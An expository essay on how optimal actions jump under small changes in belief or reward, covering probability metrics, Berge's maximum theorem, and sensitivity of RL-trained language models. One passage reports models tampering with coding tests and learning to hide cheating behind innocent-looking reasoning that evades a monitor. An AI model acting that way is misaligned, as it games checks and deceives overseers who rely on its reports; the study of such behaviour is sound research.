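# Discontinuous choice rules and the fragility of safety guarantees under small changes in belief

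## Beliefs, choice rules and what counts as a small change

A choice rule is a function from an agent's beliefs and available actions to the action, or set of actions, that the agent chooses. The most familiar example is maximising expected utility. Many choice rules are discontinuous, so an arbitrarily small change in belief can produce a completely different action. This matters for the safety of artificial agents because arguments that an agent will behave well are usually based on inferring its actions from its beliefs, and those beliefs are never exactly right.

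Suppose a machine can either continue its work or pause. Continuing yields +1 if conditions are benign and −9 if harmful, and pausing yields 0 either way. If conditions are harmful with probability p, continuing is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p on average, so the machine does best to continue when p is below 0.1 and pause when p is above 0.1. It continues at p = 0.0999 and pauses at p = 0.1001, although real evidence is rarely precise enough to distinguish those two probabilities.

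### States, values and plans

A state is a description of everything outside the agent's control that affects the outcome, here "benign" or "harmful", and the state space is the set of all states. A prior gives probabilities to the states before the evidence comes in, say 0.95 for benign and 0.05 for harmful. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action a is the average of its utilities u(a, s) over the states s, weighted by their probabilities:

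EU(a) = Σ P(s) u(a, s).

At p = 0.05 this gives 0.5 for continuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* considers whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10, so taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it 4. Changing the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8 keeps their order but makes leaving the umbrella better, by 4.4 to 4. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. Multiplying them all by the same positive number never changes the choice, so a gap in expected utility is large or small only relative to the stakes.

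Evidence E changes the prior P(X) to the posterior P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E). Suppose the machine has an alarm that sounds with probability 0.8 in harmful conditions and 0.1 in benign ones. If the prior probability of harm is 0.05, the probability of both harm and an alarm is 0.04, and the total probability of an alarm is 0.135. When the alarm sounds, the posterior probability of harm is therefore 0.04 / 0.135, or about 0.30. Continuing is then worth about −2, so the machine should pause.

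A policy is a plan that settles what to do in every situation, such as "continue unless the alarm sounds". *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a primer on the theory of learning agents, defines a policy as a function from histories of actions and observations to probability distributions over actions, so a policy may involve chance. In its example, a bird chooses among levers that sometimes release seeds. The bird tosses a coin between two levers at first, and later steps on the lever with the best record two-thirds of the time and acts at random otherwise. For the machine, continuing unless the alarm sounds has expected utility 0.765 if the prior of 0.05 is correct, while continuing regardless has 0.5. The difference of 0.265 is the regret of continuing regardless, which is the utility lost by following that policy instead of the best one for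 the true situation.

A single prior may claim more than the evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) takes the probability that the Earth's surface will be, on average, over four degrees warmer by 2080, and asks why anyone should settle on 0.75 and not 0.75001. The usual alternative is a set of probability distributions, which the article pictures as a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. If the set is closed (it contains its own limits) and convex (it contains every weighted average of its members), it is a credal set. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) gives the definition of the lower expectation for a finite state space:

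E̲(f) = min of E_P(f) over all P in the credal set.

When beliefs are represented by a set of probability distributions, the lower expectation of a payoff f is the smallest expected value of f under any distribution in the set. If the machine's designers know only that p lies between 0.05 and 0.12, the expected utility of continuing lies between −0.2 and 0.5, so its lower expectation is −0.2. Pausing has a lower expectation of 0, so the machine pauses under maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the highest lower expectation.

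Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers a coin that lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a hedge pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails has the highest expected utility if the probability of heads is below 2/5, the hedge if it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and the bet on heads if it is above 2/3. All three ranges overlap the credal set, so if someone insists on a single prior, their arbitrary choice of prior from that set determines which bet they take.

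### Continuity of a function and of a set-valued rule

A function f is continuous at a point x if we can keep f(y) as close to f(x) as we like by keeping y close enough to x. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that d(x, y) < δ implies |f(x) − f(y)| < ε, where d is the distance between inputs.

The best expected utility the machine can achieve is V(p) = max(0, 1 − 10p). This function has a kink at 0.1 but no jump, and changing p by at most ε/10 changes V by at most ε. The chosen action does jump at 0.1. If we write 1 for continue and 0 for pause, and take ε = ½, then no δ is small enough to keep the action within ε of its value at 0.1, because there are always beliefs within δ of 0.1 at which the machine continues and others at which it pauses.

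At exactly p = 0.1 the two actions tie, and it is more accurate to let the rule return a set. Let A*(p) be the set of best actions. Then A*(p) is {continue} for p < 0.1, {continue, pause} for p = 0.1 and {pause} for p > 0.1. Continuity of a set-valued rule has two halves, which can hold separately:

- Upper hemicontinuity: if beliefs pₙ approach p, and actions aₙ that are best at pₙ approach an action a, then a is best at p. (This form of the definition suits finite or, more generally, compact sets of actions.)
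- Lower hemicontinuity: if beliefs pₙ approach p, then every action that is best at p is a limit of actions that are best at the pₙ.

The machine's rule satisfies the upper half, because pausing is best at 0.11, 0.101, 0.1001 and so on, and is still best at the limit 0.1. The lower half fails, because continuing is also best at 0.1 but at none of the beliefs just above it. Limits of optimal actions therefore stay optimal, but an optimal action can stop being optimal after an arbitrarily small change in belief. The maximum theorem of optimisation theory generalises this pattern. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies it to language models trained by reinforcement learning, where the reward changes instead of the belief.

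Returning the set of best actions describes the tie correctly, but a machine that has to act must still pick one. A tie-breaking convention determines the choice only at 0.1. The best actions on either side still differ, so even if the machine tosses a fair coin at the tie, its behavior still jumps from certainly continuing to certainly pausing as its belief crosses 0.1.

### Measures of closeness

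For the two-state machine, the distance between two beliefs is the difference between their values of p. With more states, there are many ways to measure distance, and two beliefs can be close by one measure and far apart by another, so "a small change in belief" has no definite meaning until the measure is specified. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) compares ten of these measures.

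**Total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

On a countable state space, the total variation distance between P and Q is half the sum of |P(s) − Q(s)| over the states. It runs from 0 to 1. Some authors use twice this number, so readers need to check the convention before comparing bounds. In decision theory, its main use is to bound changes in expected utility. If utilities lie between m and M, moving from P to Q changes the expected utility of an action by at most (M − m) × TV(P, Q). Moving p from 0.09 to 0.11 is a total variation distance of 0.02. The utilities of continuing span 10 units, so its expected utility can change by at most 0.2. It changes by exactly this amount, from 0.1 to −0.1.

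**Weak convergence** is looser than convergence in total variation. Distributions Pₙ converge weakly to P if the expectation of every bounded continuous function under Pₙ converges to its expectation under P. For example, suppose P₁ puts all its probability on 0.9, P₂ on 0.99, P₃ on 0.999 and so on, while P puts all its probability on 1. The expectations of a bounded continuous function f are then f(0.9), f(0.99), f(0.999) and so on, which approach f(1), so the sequence converges weakly to P. But the event "the outcome is exactly 1" has probability 0 under every Pₙ and probability 1 under P, so the total variation distance from Pₙ to P is always 1, the largest possible value.

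Which verdict is relevant depends on the payoffs. If the number is the load on a cable and the damage rises smoothly with the load, a belief in 0.999 is nearly as good as a belief in 1. If the cable snaps at a load of exactly 1 and holds at anything less, the two beliefs differ on whether it snaps. The two verdicts also disagree in ordinary statistics. As Gibbs and Su point out, the number of successes in n independent trials, suitably rescaled, converges weakly to the normal distribution, yet for every n the two are at total variation distance 1, since the count takes only finitely many values and the normal distribution assigns each of them probability zero. The verdicts disagree for long-lived agents too. If two environments behave identically for a million steps and then differ for certain, their total variation distance is again 1, but they are close in the weak sense if histories that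 first differ late count as close.

The Prokhorov metric measures weak closeness. Roughly, it is the smallest ε for which one can pair draws from the two distributions so that they lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − ε. Unlike total variation, it requires a distance between states. It never exceeds total variation, so closeness in total variation implies weak closeness. On a finite state space the two notions of convergence agree, so the disagreement above can arise only with infinitely many states.

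**KL divergence** compares probabilities by their ratio. For a countable state space,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(s) log [P(s) / Q(s)].

It is not a true distance, because it depends on the order of P and Q and does not satisfy the triangle inequality. It is infinite whenever P gives positive probability to a state that Q rules out. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, by the inequality 2 TV² ≤ KL, so a divergence of 0.02 allows a total variation distance of at most 0.1. There is no guarantee the other way. Three pairs of distributions show how far the measures can part (for the machine, the two states count as one unit apart):

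| Pair | Total variation | Prokhorov | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm has probability 0.09 or 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | about 0.002 in either order |
| Harm has probability 0.01 or 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | infinite from 0.01 to 0, about 0.01 from 0 to 0.01 |
| All probability at 0.999 or at 1 | 1 | 0.001 | infinite in either order |

**Hausdorff distance** extends any of the true distances from single distributions to sets. It is how far one must go, at worst, from a point of either set to reach the other set. For sets M and N,

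d_H(M, N) = max { sup over P in M of inf over Q in N of d(P, Q), sup over Q in N of inf over P in M of d(P, Q) }.

If one credal set allows harm probabilities from 0.05 to 0.12 and another from 0.05 to 0.20, the Hausdorff distance between them is 0.08, because the point farthest from the other set is 0.20, which is 0.08 from 0.12. The Hausdorff distance depends on the underlying metric d. The set containing only the point mass at 0.999 and the set containing only the point mass at 1 are 1 apart if d is total variation, but 0.001 apart if d is the Prokhorov metric. Cattaneo proves in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* that when d is twice total variation, the Hausdorff distance between two credal sets equals the largest gap between their lower expectations over all payoffs with values between −1 and 1. Two credal sets that are close in this sense therefore give every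 such payoff nearly the same worst-case value.

### What can change and what can jump

The simplest change is a change of prior, where the states and hypotheses stay fixed and only their probabilities change. Moving p from 0.09 to 0.11 is an example.

A change of hypothesis set adds or removes a hypothesis about how the world works. The effect of adding one depends on whether it is given a weight. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that can combine hypotheses either by averaging them with prior weights or by taking their union without weights and judging each action by the hypothesis least favourable to it. Suppose the machine starts with one hypothesis, that harm has probability 0.02, so continuing is worth 0.8. Someone then adds the hypothesis that harm is certain. If the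 new hypothesis has a weight of 0.001, the overall probability of harm rises to about 0.021 and continuing is still worth 0.79. If the hypotheses are combined without weights, the lower expectation of continuing falls from 0.8 to −9, which is close to the largest possible change.

A change of state space alters the list of possibilities. The distance between two distributions on different lists is undefined until both are placed on a common list. Suppose the machine's designers add a third state, "catastrophe", with utility −1,000,000 for continuing, and give it probability 0.00001, taken from "benign". If the old prior gives the new state probability zero, the total variation distance is only 0.00001. Yet starting from p = 0.05, the expected utility of continuing drops from 0.5 to about −9.5, because the new state widens the range of utilities. Redescribing the same possibilities can also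 change the agent's choice if the prior depends on the description. An agent that spreads probability evenly over its states will pause if the list has one harmful state and eight benign ones, since harm then has probability 1/9. If someone divides the same benign conditions into ten states, the agent has learned nothing new, but harm now has probability 1/11 and the agent continues.

The value achieved, the action chosen and the updated belief are all outputs that can jump, and proving that one varies smoothly does not prove that the others do. Near p = 0.1, the machine's action jumps but its expected utility barely changes, so the jump is harmless by the machine's own utilities. That continuity protects only someone who shares the machine's utility function. If an overseer puts harm at −90 instead of −9, the machine's decision to continue at p = 0.0999 is worth about −8.1 to the overseer,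 and its decision to pause at p = 0.1001 is worth 0.

A small change in a prior can cause a large change in the updated belief, even when no choice of action is involved. Suppose one prior gives probability 1 in a million to "harm and alarm" and 99 in a million to "no harm and alarm", and a second prior swaps these two numbers but is otherwise the same. The total variation distance between the priors is only 0.000098, but if the alarm sounds, the posterior probability of harm is 0.01 under the first and 0.99 under the second. Cattaneo proves that Bayesian updating is continuous wherever the evidence has positive probability, but it can become arbitrarily steep as that probability approaches zero, and it is undefined at zero. The usual updating rules for credal sets, by contrast, are discontinuous. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) also cautions that no single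 operation is "the" update of an imprecise model, so a claim that such beliefs vary continuously has to specify the updating rule as well as the distance.

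## Why the best action jumps when its value does not

The continue-or-pause machine's action jumps at p = 0.1, while its expected utility barely changes. This is an instance of a general pattern explained by the maximum theorem, which the French mathematician Claude Berge proved in 1959.

### Berge's maximum theorem

The theorem covers any optimisation problem that depends on a parameter, here the belief p. Let F(p) be the set of actions available at p and EU(a, p) the expected utility of action a at p. As before, V(p) is the best achievable expected utility and A*(p) the set of best actions. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Voorneveld, 2013) states the classical version for costs instead of utilities. In terms of utilities, if EU is continuous, F is both upper and lower hemicontinuous, and each F(p) is nonempty and compact (for sets of real numbers,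 closed and bounded), then V is continuous and A* is upper hemicontinuous.

The proof is short if the same finite list of actions is available at every belief. Take two beliefs p and q, and let ε be the largest change in any action's expected utility between them. If b is best at p, then

V(q) ≥ EU(b, q) ≥ EU(b, p) − ε = V(p) − ε.

Swapping p and q gives V(p) ≥ V(q) − ε, so V changes by at most ε, which shrinks to zero as q approaches p.

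Now suppose some action c falls short of the best expected utility at p by g > 0. If q is so close to p that no action's expected utility changes by as much as g/2, then c is still not best at q. Since only finitely many actions fall short at p, we can choose one neighbourhood of p in which none of them is best. For every q in that neighbourhood, A*(q) is a subset of A*(p). A small enough change in belief can therefore remove actions from the set of best actions but cannot add any.

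The argument allows options to be removed, as happens to the machine's options at p = 0.1. Berge's conditions rule out the opposite pattern, in which a set-valued rule is lower but not upper hemicontinuous. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives an example of such a rule, which returns the whole interval [0, 1] for t < 1 but only {0} at t = 1.

The condition on available actions is easy to violate. Suppose a regulation lets the machine continue only if its probability of harm, p, is at most 0.05. Continuing is worth 0.5 at p = 0.05, but just above 0.05 the machine must pause and gets 0, so the achievable value itself jumps. The lecture notes prove separately that lower hemicontinuity of F stops V from dropping suddenly as the belief moves away from a point, and that upper hemicontinuity with compact values stops V from rising suddenly. A hard limit on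 belief breaks lower hemicontinuity, because an action available at the limit is unavailable just above it.

### Why every deterministic rule must jump

A cleverer way of breaking ties cannot remove the jump, and neither can replacing expected utility with another criterion. Suppose a rule assigns one action from a finite list to every belief, and that it chooses to continue at belief P and to pause at belief Q. Move gradually from P to Q through the mixtures

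P_t = (1 − t)P + tQ, for t from 0 to 1.

Let t* be the least upper bound of the values of t at which the rule chooses to continue. If the rule continues at t*, then t* is below 1 and the rule does something else at every t above it. If the rule does something else at t*, then it continues at values of t below t* and arbitrarily close to it. Either way, the action changes at t*. The total variation distance between P_t and P_s is |t − s| times the distance between P and Q, so an arbitrarily small change in belief, even by this strict measure, can change the action.

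The set of beliefs is connected, meaning that it cannot be split into two separate open pieces, and a continuous function from a connected set to a finite set is constant. A deterministic rule without jumps therefore always chooses the same action. This applies to maximin, rules of thumb and lookup tables. It also applies to rules that act on credal sets, since one credal set can be moved gradually into another. An agent with finitely many actions that responds to evidence must switch somewhere, so a jump is not in itself a sign of bad design.

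An agent can avoid the jump if it has a continuum of actions and the right payoffs. Suppose the machine chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, and both the benefit and the harm are proportional to speed. The expected utility is then (1 − 10p)a, and the best speed still jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.1. If running also causes wear that costs a²/2, the machine maximises

(1 − 10p)a − a²/2,

and the best speed is 1 − 10p for p up to 0.1 and 0 above that. It falls steadily, and at p = 0.099 the machine is already down to a speed of 0.01. The wear cost makes the expected utility strictly concave in speed, so there is only one best speed at each belief, and an upper hemicontinuous rule that always returns a single action is continuous. Many decisions have no intermediate options, however. For those, the remaining way to avoid a jump is to let the probabilities of the actions vary smoothly.

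### How much a wrong belief can cost

Suppose all utilities lie between m and M, with range R = M − m, and the belief moves from P to Q by a total variation distance d. The bound of Rd on the change in an action's expected utility follows from writing that change as

EU_P(a) − EU_Q(a) = Σ [P(s) − Q(s)] [u(a, s) − m].

Subtracting m does not change the sum, because the probabilities in P and Q both sum to 1. In the states where P(s) is larger than Q(s), the excess probability adds up to d, and each unit of it contributes at most R. The other states contribute zero or less. The sum is therefore at most Rd, and the same argument with P and Q exchanged gives the bound in the other direction.

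Now suppose the agent acts on P when Q is correct. Let a be its best action under P, let b be any other action, and let g be the decision gap, which is the difference in expected utility under P between a and the next best action. Then

EU_Q(b) − EU_Q(a) = [EU_Q(b) − EU_P(b)] + [EU_P(b) − EU_P(a)] + [EU_P(a) − EU_Q(a)] ≤ Rd − g + Rd = 2Rd − g.

Two bounds follow:

- The regret of acting on P is at most 2Rd, since g is never negative.
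- If g is greater than 2Rd, every other action is worse than a under Q as well, so the choice stays the same.

The factor of 2 is necessary in general. Suppose one bet pays 1 on heads, another pays 1 on tails, and the agent thinks the coin is fair and picks heads. If the true probability of heads is 0.5 − d, the bet on heads is worth 0.5 − d and the bet on tails is worth 0.5 + d. Here R is 1 and the regret is 2d.

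For the machine, R is 10. Moving p from 0.099 to 0.101 changes the distribution by a total variation distance of 0.002, so no expected utility can change by more than 0.02, and the regret is at most 0.04. The value of continuing falls from 0.01 to −0.01. A machine that believes p = 0.099 when the truth is 0.101 continues and loses 0.01 by its own utilities. The decision gap of 0.01 is below 0.04, so the bound does not guarantee that the choice stays the same, and here the choice changes.

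The probability that the machine causes harm changes much more. Harm occurs only if the machine continues in harmful conditions, which has probability 0.099 at p = 0.099 and 0 at p = 0.101. If a designer promises that the probability of harm is below 0.01, the promise holds at the higher belief, but at the lower one the probability is almost ten times the promised limit. The regret bound does not help the designer, because it is stated in the machine's own utilities.

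The decision-gap bound is more useful further from the switching point. At p = 0.05, the expected utility of continuing is 0.5 higher than that of pausing, so no change in belief smaller than 0.5/20 = 0.025 can alter the choice. The true margin is 0.05. The bound is too cautious because it allows for changes in both actions' expected utilities, but pausing is always worth 0.

Analysts have computed such margins since the 1960s. Isaacs (1963), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, derived a measure of a choice's sensitivity to errors in subjective probabilities. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968) re-examined the problem and gave an iterative algorithm for finding the smallest change in an initial estimate that makes another action best. In Troffaes's coin example, if the coin is fair, the hedge is worth 2.5 and each one-sided bet is worth 2. The general bound guarantees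 that the hedge remains best for changes of less than 0.5/8 = 0.0625, while the smallest change that displaces it is 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4.

In practice, the more important question is often how far the belief can move before switching is worth the trouble. *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution* looks for the nearest prior at which the new best decision would save a fixed amount ε over the old one. At every nearer prior, the old decision is within ε of the best. If the machine starts at p = 0.05 and ε is 0.2, that nearest prior is p = 0.12, where pausing saves 0.2. The machine's best action has already changed by then, but continuing is still nearly as good by its own utilities.

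All of these bounds require R to be finite, so they give no protection when utilities are unbounded.

### Sequences of decisions

Xu extends the analysis to agents that act repeatedly, and varies the reward function instead of the belief. The two kinds of change are related because an agent that is unsure which reward function applies, and will learn nothing more about it, maximises the average reward under its belief. A small change in that belief therefore changes the reward it maximises only slightly.

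In Xu's model, the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′, over and over. (R stands for the reward function from here on, no longer for the range of utilities.) Each later reward counts for less by a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1. The optimal action value Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

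Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Suppose two reward functions differ by at most δ at every state and action, and let D be the largest difference between their optimal action values. The immediate rewards differ by at most δ and the discounted future values by at most γD. Hence D ≤ δ + γD, so

D ≤ δ / (1 − γ).

Optimal action values are therefore Lipschitz continuous in the reward, meaning they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in reward. With γ = 0.99 the multiple is 100, so a reward error of δ = 0.001 at every step can change a value by as much as 0.1. The earlier reasoning about decision gaps also applies, so an action stays optimal in a state if its value there exceeds that of every other action by more than 2δ/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in this example.

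Berge's theorem then implies that the set of optimal actions in each state is upper hemicontinuous in the reward. Xu also proves that the optimal policy is continuous on any neighbourhood of reward functions for which every state has a unique optimal action. A language model's actions are the finitely many tokens (words or pieces of words) it can write next. Because the optimal token can't change gradually from one to another, it stays exactly the same in each state as the reward varies continuously, until the reward reaches a tie. This is a stronger result than Xu's gloss that small adjustments lead to minor changes in text.

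Xu constructs the jump in a state where two actions, a₁ and a₂, are both optimal. Xu raises the value of a₂ by a small ε, without raising the value of any action tied with it, and solves the Bellman equation backwards for the reward function that produces the new values. That reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, but it makes a₂ the only optimal action in that state, so a deterministic policy that picked a₁ must switch to a₂ to stay optimal.

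Choosing at random among tied actions does not prevent the jump. If m actions are tied and the policy gives each a probability of 1/m, the small change raises the probability of a₂ from 1/m to 1. The total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.99 for a hundred, and it does not shrink as ε goes to zero. The randomness disappears because the policy randomizes only among actions that are exactly optimal, and after the change only a₂ is. Policies that give nearly optimal actions nearly equal probability avoid this jump, and Xu proves that adding a bonus for randomness to the objective restores continuity.

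The Lipschitz result requires the two reward functions to be close everywhere. A reward model learned from human judgements may be accurate for most responses and badly wrong for a few. If it overrates a single rare response by 10 points, its average error can be tiny, but a policy that maximises the learned reward will choose that response. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows mathematically that, for many reward-learning methods, large classes of realistic training data do not guarantee that the best policy for the learned reward has low regret under the true one. A small error on the training data therefore does not establish the closeness that the Lipschitz result requires.

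### Evidence from trained language models

Xu ran three training runs to test whether small changes in reward produce large changes in a real model. Each started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters that processes text and images. The prompts came in three classes (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model, and training made one pass through the data with eight sampled responses per prompt. The runs differed as follows:

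| Run | Reward models | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model-1 | original | full set |
| Model-2 | safety model slightly modified, other two unchanged | same as Model-1 |
| Model-3 | same as Model-1 | about 200 ambiguous prompts removed |

Human annotators found the removed prompts hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu compared the models on safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from the training data. The modified safety reward shifted scores widely across these benchmarks, and removing the 200 prompts also made a large difference.

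The results show that training can be sensitive to choices that a developer might consider minor, but they are weaker evidence for a discontinuity. The theorem is about arbitrarily small changes to the reward, and Xu plots the benchmark scores without measuring how far the modified safety reward departs from the original. Each condition also has only one run. Xu notes elsewhere that sampling noise makes training results vary between runs, which could account for some of the difference. A second software framework gave comparable final performance, so noise alone is a less likely explanation. A direct test would shrink the change in reward step by step, with several runs at each step, and check whether the difference in behaviour shrinks with it.

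The experiment differs from the theorem in two more ways. First, the training objective included a small penalty, with coefficient 0.001, for departing from the starting model. With such a penalty, the optimal policy can change steeply with the reward, but it does not jump. Second, removing prompts changes the data but not the reward functions. Xu argues that removing prompts changes how the model weighs the three rewards against each other, which is plausible, but the experiment did not measure this. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical validation.

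The rest of Xu's evidence is a reinterpretation of other people's experiments. In one, OpenAI researchers trained o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the code passed its tests. The models learned to tamper with the tests, and cheating attempts reached nearly 80%. When the researchers also penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, the models passed more tests honestly. But they also learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and the monitor almost never caught this kind of cheating. Xu interprets the result as an abrupt shift between two strategies, but concedes that nobody knows how large the change in reward was.

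The other main example is instruction-following. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several Qwen models to solve mathematics problems, then measured whether the models still followed constraints in the prompt, such as the required format or length. For Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers rose from 13.59% to 28.39%, while responses that met every constraint fell from 15.95% to 10.48%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, responses that met every constraint fell only from 10.00% to 9.52%.

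Both cases fit a simpler explanation that Xu also formalises. Suppose the training reward omits something the designers care about, and the trained policy reaches a situation where some action that is optimal for the training reward would do better on the omitted part than the action the policy takes. The policy is then not optimal for the complete reward. This proposition concerns a fixed difference between two objectives and involves no jump. A grader that can be fooled gives a cheating model full marks however precisely the designers specify the rest of the reward, and a drop of half a percentage point in instruction-following is hardly a jump. The experiments are good evidence that models exploit incomplete rewards, but none of them compares two nearly identical rewards.

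### When ties are common

By one standard argument, ties hardly ever happen. Two actions a and b tie when

Σ P(s) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] = 0.

Unless the two actions have the same utility in every state, the beliefs that satisfy this equation form at most a slice with no thickness through the set of all beliefs, like a line across a square. A belief drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of lying on the slice. For the machine, the slice is the single point p = 0.1.

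An agent that makes many decisions will still often come close to a tie. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it lies within 0.001 of the switching point with probability 0.002. Over a million decisions, an error of 0.001 in the belief could reverse the choice in about 2,000 cases.

Other ties hold at every belief because the actions have the same utility in every state. No change in the probabilities can break such a tie, but an arbitrarily small change in the utilities can. Rewards for language models often create ties of this kind. Xu points out that when a reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, a vast number of different responses receive the same reward. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) states this precisely for training with automatically checked answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, any policy that always gives the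 best answer is optimal, whether the text before it is clear reasoning, gibberish or a fabricated justification. If a thousand complete responses are tied and the policy picks among them uniformly, a tiny bonus for one of them can move the policy by a total variation distance of 0.999.

Discounting breaks some of these ties. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.37 if it arrives after 100 tokens and 0.13 after 200, so the shorter of two correct responses is strictly better. Long and short correct responses tie only if later rewards count in full (γ = 1). The multiple 1/(1 − γ) is then infinite, but T can replace it if responses have at most T tokens, so values remain continuous in the reward.

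*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how developers often cannot specify the intended reward exactly, so they train on a proxy. This is largely why rewards ignore important features. When the proxy gives equal scores to responses that differ in honesty or safety, noise or a minor revision of the reward model may determine which one is chosen.

Designers can also break ties deliberately. Aggarwal and Welleck gave models a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for each token by which the response missed a requested length. The models learned to control their length and gave more correct answers than a baseline with a hard token limit. Xu presents this as a small extra reward causing a useful policy jump. But the extra reward is small only per token. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.3, and missing it by more than 3,333 subtracts more than the reward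 for a correct answer. The experiment shows that a tie-breaking reward can work, but not how small it can be.

Someone else's optimisation can also push an agent to a tie. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* studies problems in which a leader chooses x and a follower then responds with its best action y. In one example, the follower maximises xy with y between 0 and 1, and the leader minimises the cost |x| + y. The follower chooses 0 if x is negative and 1 if x is positive, and is indifferent at x = 0. The leader's cost is 0.1 at x = −0.1 and 0.001 at x = −0.001, and it keeps falling as x approaches the follower's tie from below. At x = 0 the cost may be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how the follower breaks the tie. If the leader assumes the worst, the problem has no solution, because the leader can always improve on a negative x by moving closer to zero.

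## Infinite state spaces and unbounded stakes

When utilities are unbounded, a small change in belief can cause a jump in an action's expected utility, as well as in which action is chosen. Suppose an agent is certain that an action pays 0. A nearby belief, at total variation distance d, assigns probability d to a payoff of 1/d² and the remaining probability to a payoff of 0. Under that belief the action's expected utility is d × 1/d² = 1/d, which is 1,000 at d = 0.001 and 1,000,000 at d = 0.000001. Expected utility therefore grows without limit as the second belief approaches the first. This cannot happen with finitely many states and fixed utilities, because the utilities then have a maximum and a minimum.

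### St Petersburg and Pasadena

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n. That outcome has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each n contributes 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. If an action has finite expected utility under a belief P, mixing the St Petersburg game into P with any positive weight w makes the action's expected utility infinite, even if w is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The new belief is within a total variation distance w of P, so expected utility is discontinuous at every belief where it is finite.

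Infinite values also make it hard to compare actions. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) mention the "Petrograd" gamble, which always pays one unit more than St Petersburg. Petrograd is presumably better, yet both gambles have infinite expected utility. An agent that gives each of its options some small chance of leading to a St Petersburg game cannot rank them by expected utility.

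Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations*, introduced the Pasadena game, in which rewards alternate with penalties. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying by the probabilities gives the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …,

which adds up to ln 2, or about 0.69, in this order. But the positive terms alone sum to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity, so other orders give other totals. To reach 5, add positive terms until the total passes 5, then negative terms until it falls below 5, and so on. The terms shrink towards zero, so the total converges to 5. The states of a decision problem have no privileged order, and so nothing in the game itself singles out ln 2.

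This dependence on order also makes expected utility discontinuous in belief. Suppose one casino offers the Pasadena game but cancels all payments if the first heads comes after toss 20. The expected utility is about 0.67. A second casino does the same, except that it still pays the rewards on odd-numbered tosses from 21 to 147. The two games' payoffs differ with probability less than one in a million, but the second game is worth about 1.67. By choosing which distant rewards and penalties to keep, one can build games arbitrarily close to Pasadena in total variation with any expected utility.

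Easwaran proposed valuing the Pasadena game by its weak expectation, the number to which the average payoff over many plays converges in probability. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified version of the game to argue that this number may be a very poor guide to the value of a single play. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2008) report a proof by Terrence Fine that the usual axioms are consistent with any finite values for the St Petersburg, Pasadena and Altadena games. Altadena pays one unit more than Pasadena in every outcome, so an agent can satisfy the axioms and still prefer Pasadena.

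*What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) allows probabilities that add up over finitely many mutually exclusive events but not necessarily over infinitely many. Two agents with such probabilities can agree on the probability of every event and still assign different expectations to the same unbounded payoff.

### Stable decision problems

Kadane and Chuang (1978), in *Stable Decision Problems*, asked when a nearly correct opinion leads to a nearly optimal decision. Let L(θ, D) be the loss (negative utility) from decision D in state θ, and let H be an opinion, meaning a probability distribution over states. The agent acts on opinions Gₙ while the correct opinions are Fₙ, and both sequences converge weakly to H. For each n, the agent picks a decision Dₙ whose expected loss under Gₙ is within ε of the lowest possible. Its excess loss is

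∫ L(θ, Dₙ) dFₙ − inf over D of ∫ L(θ, D) dFₙ.

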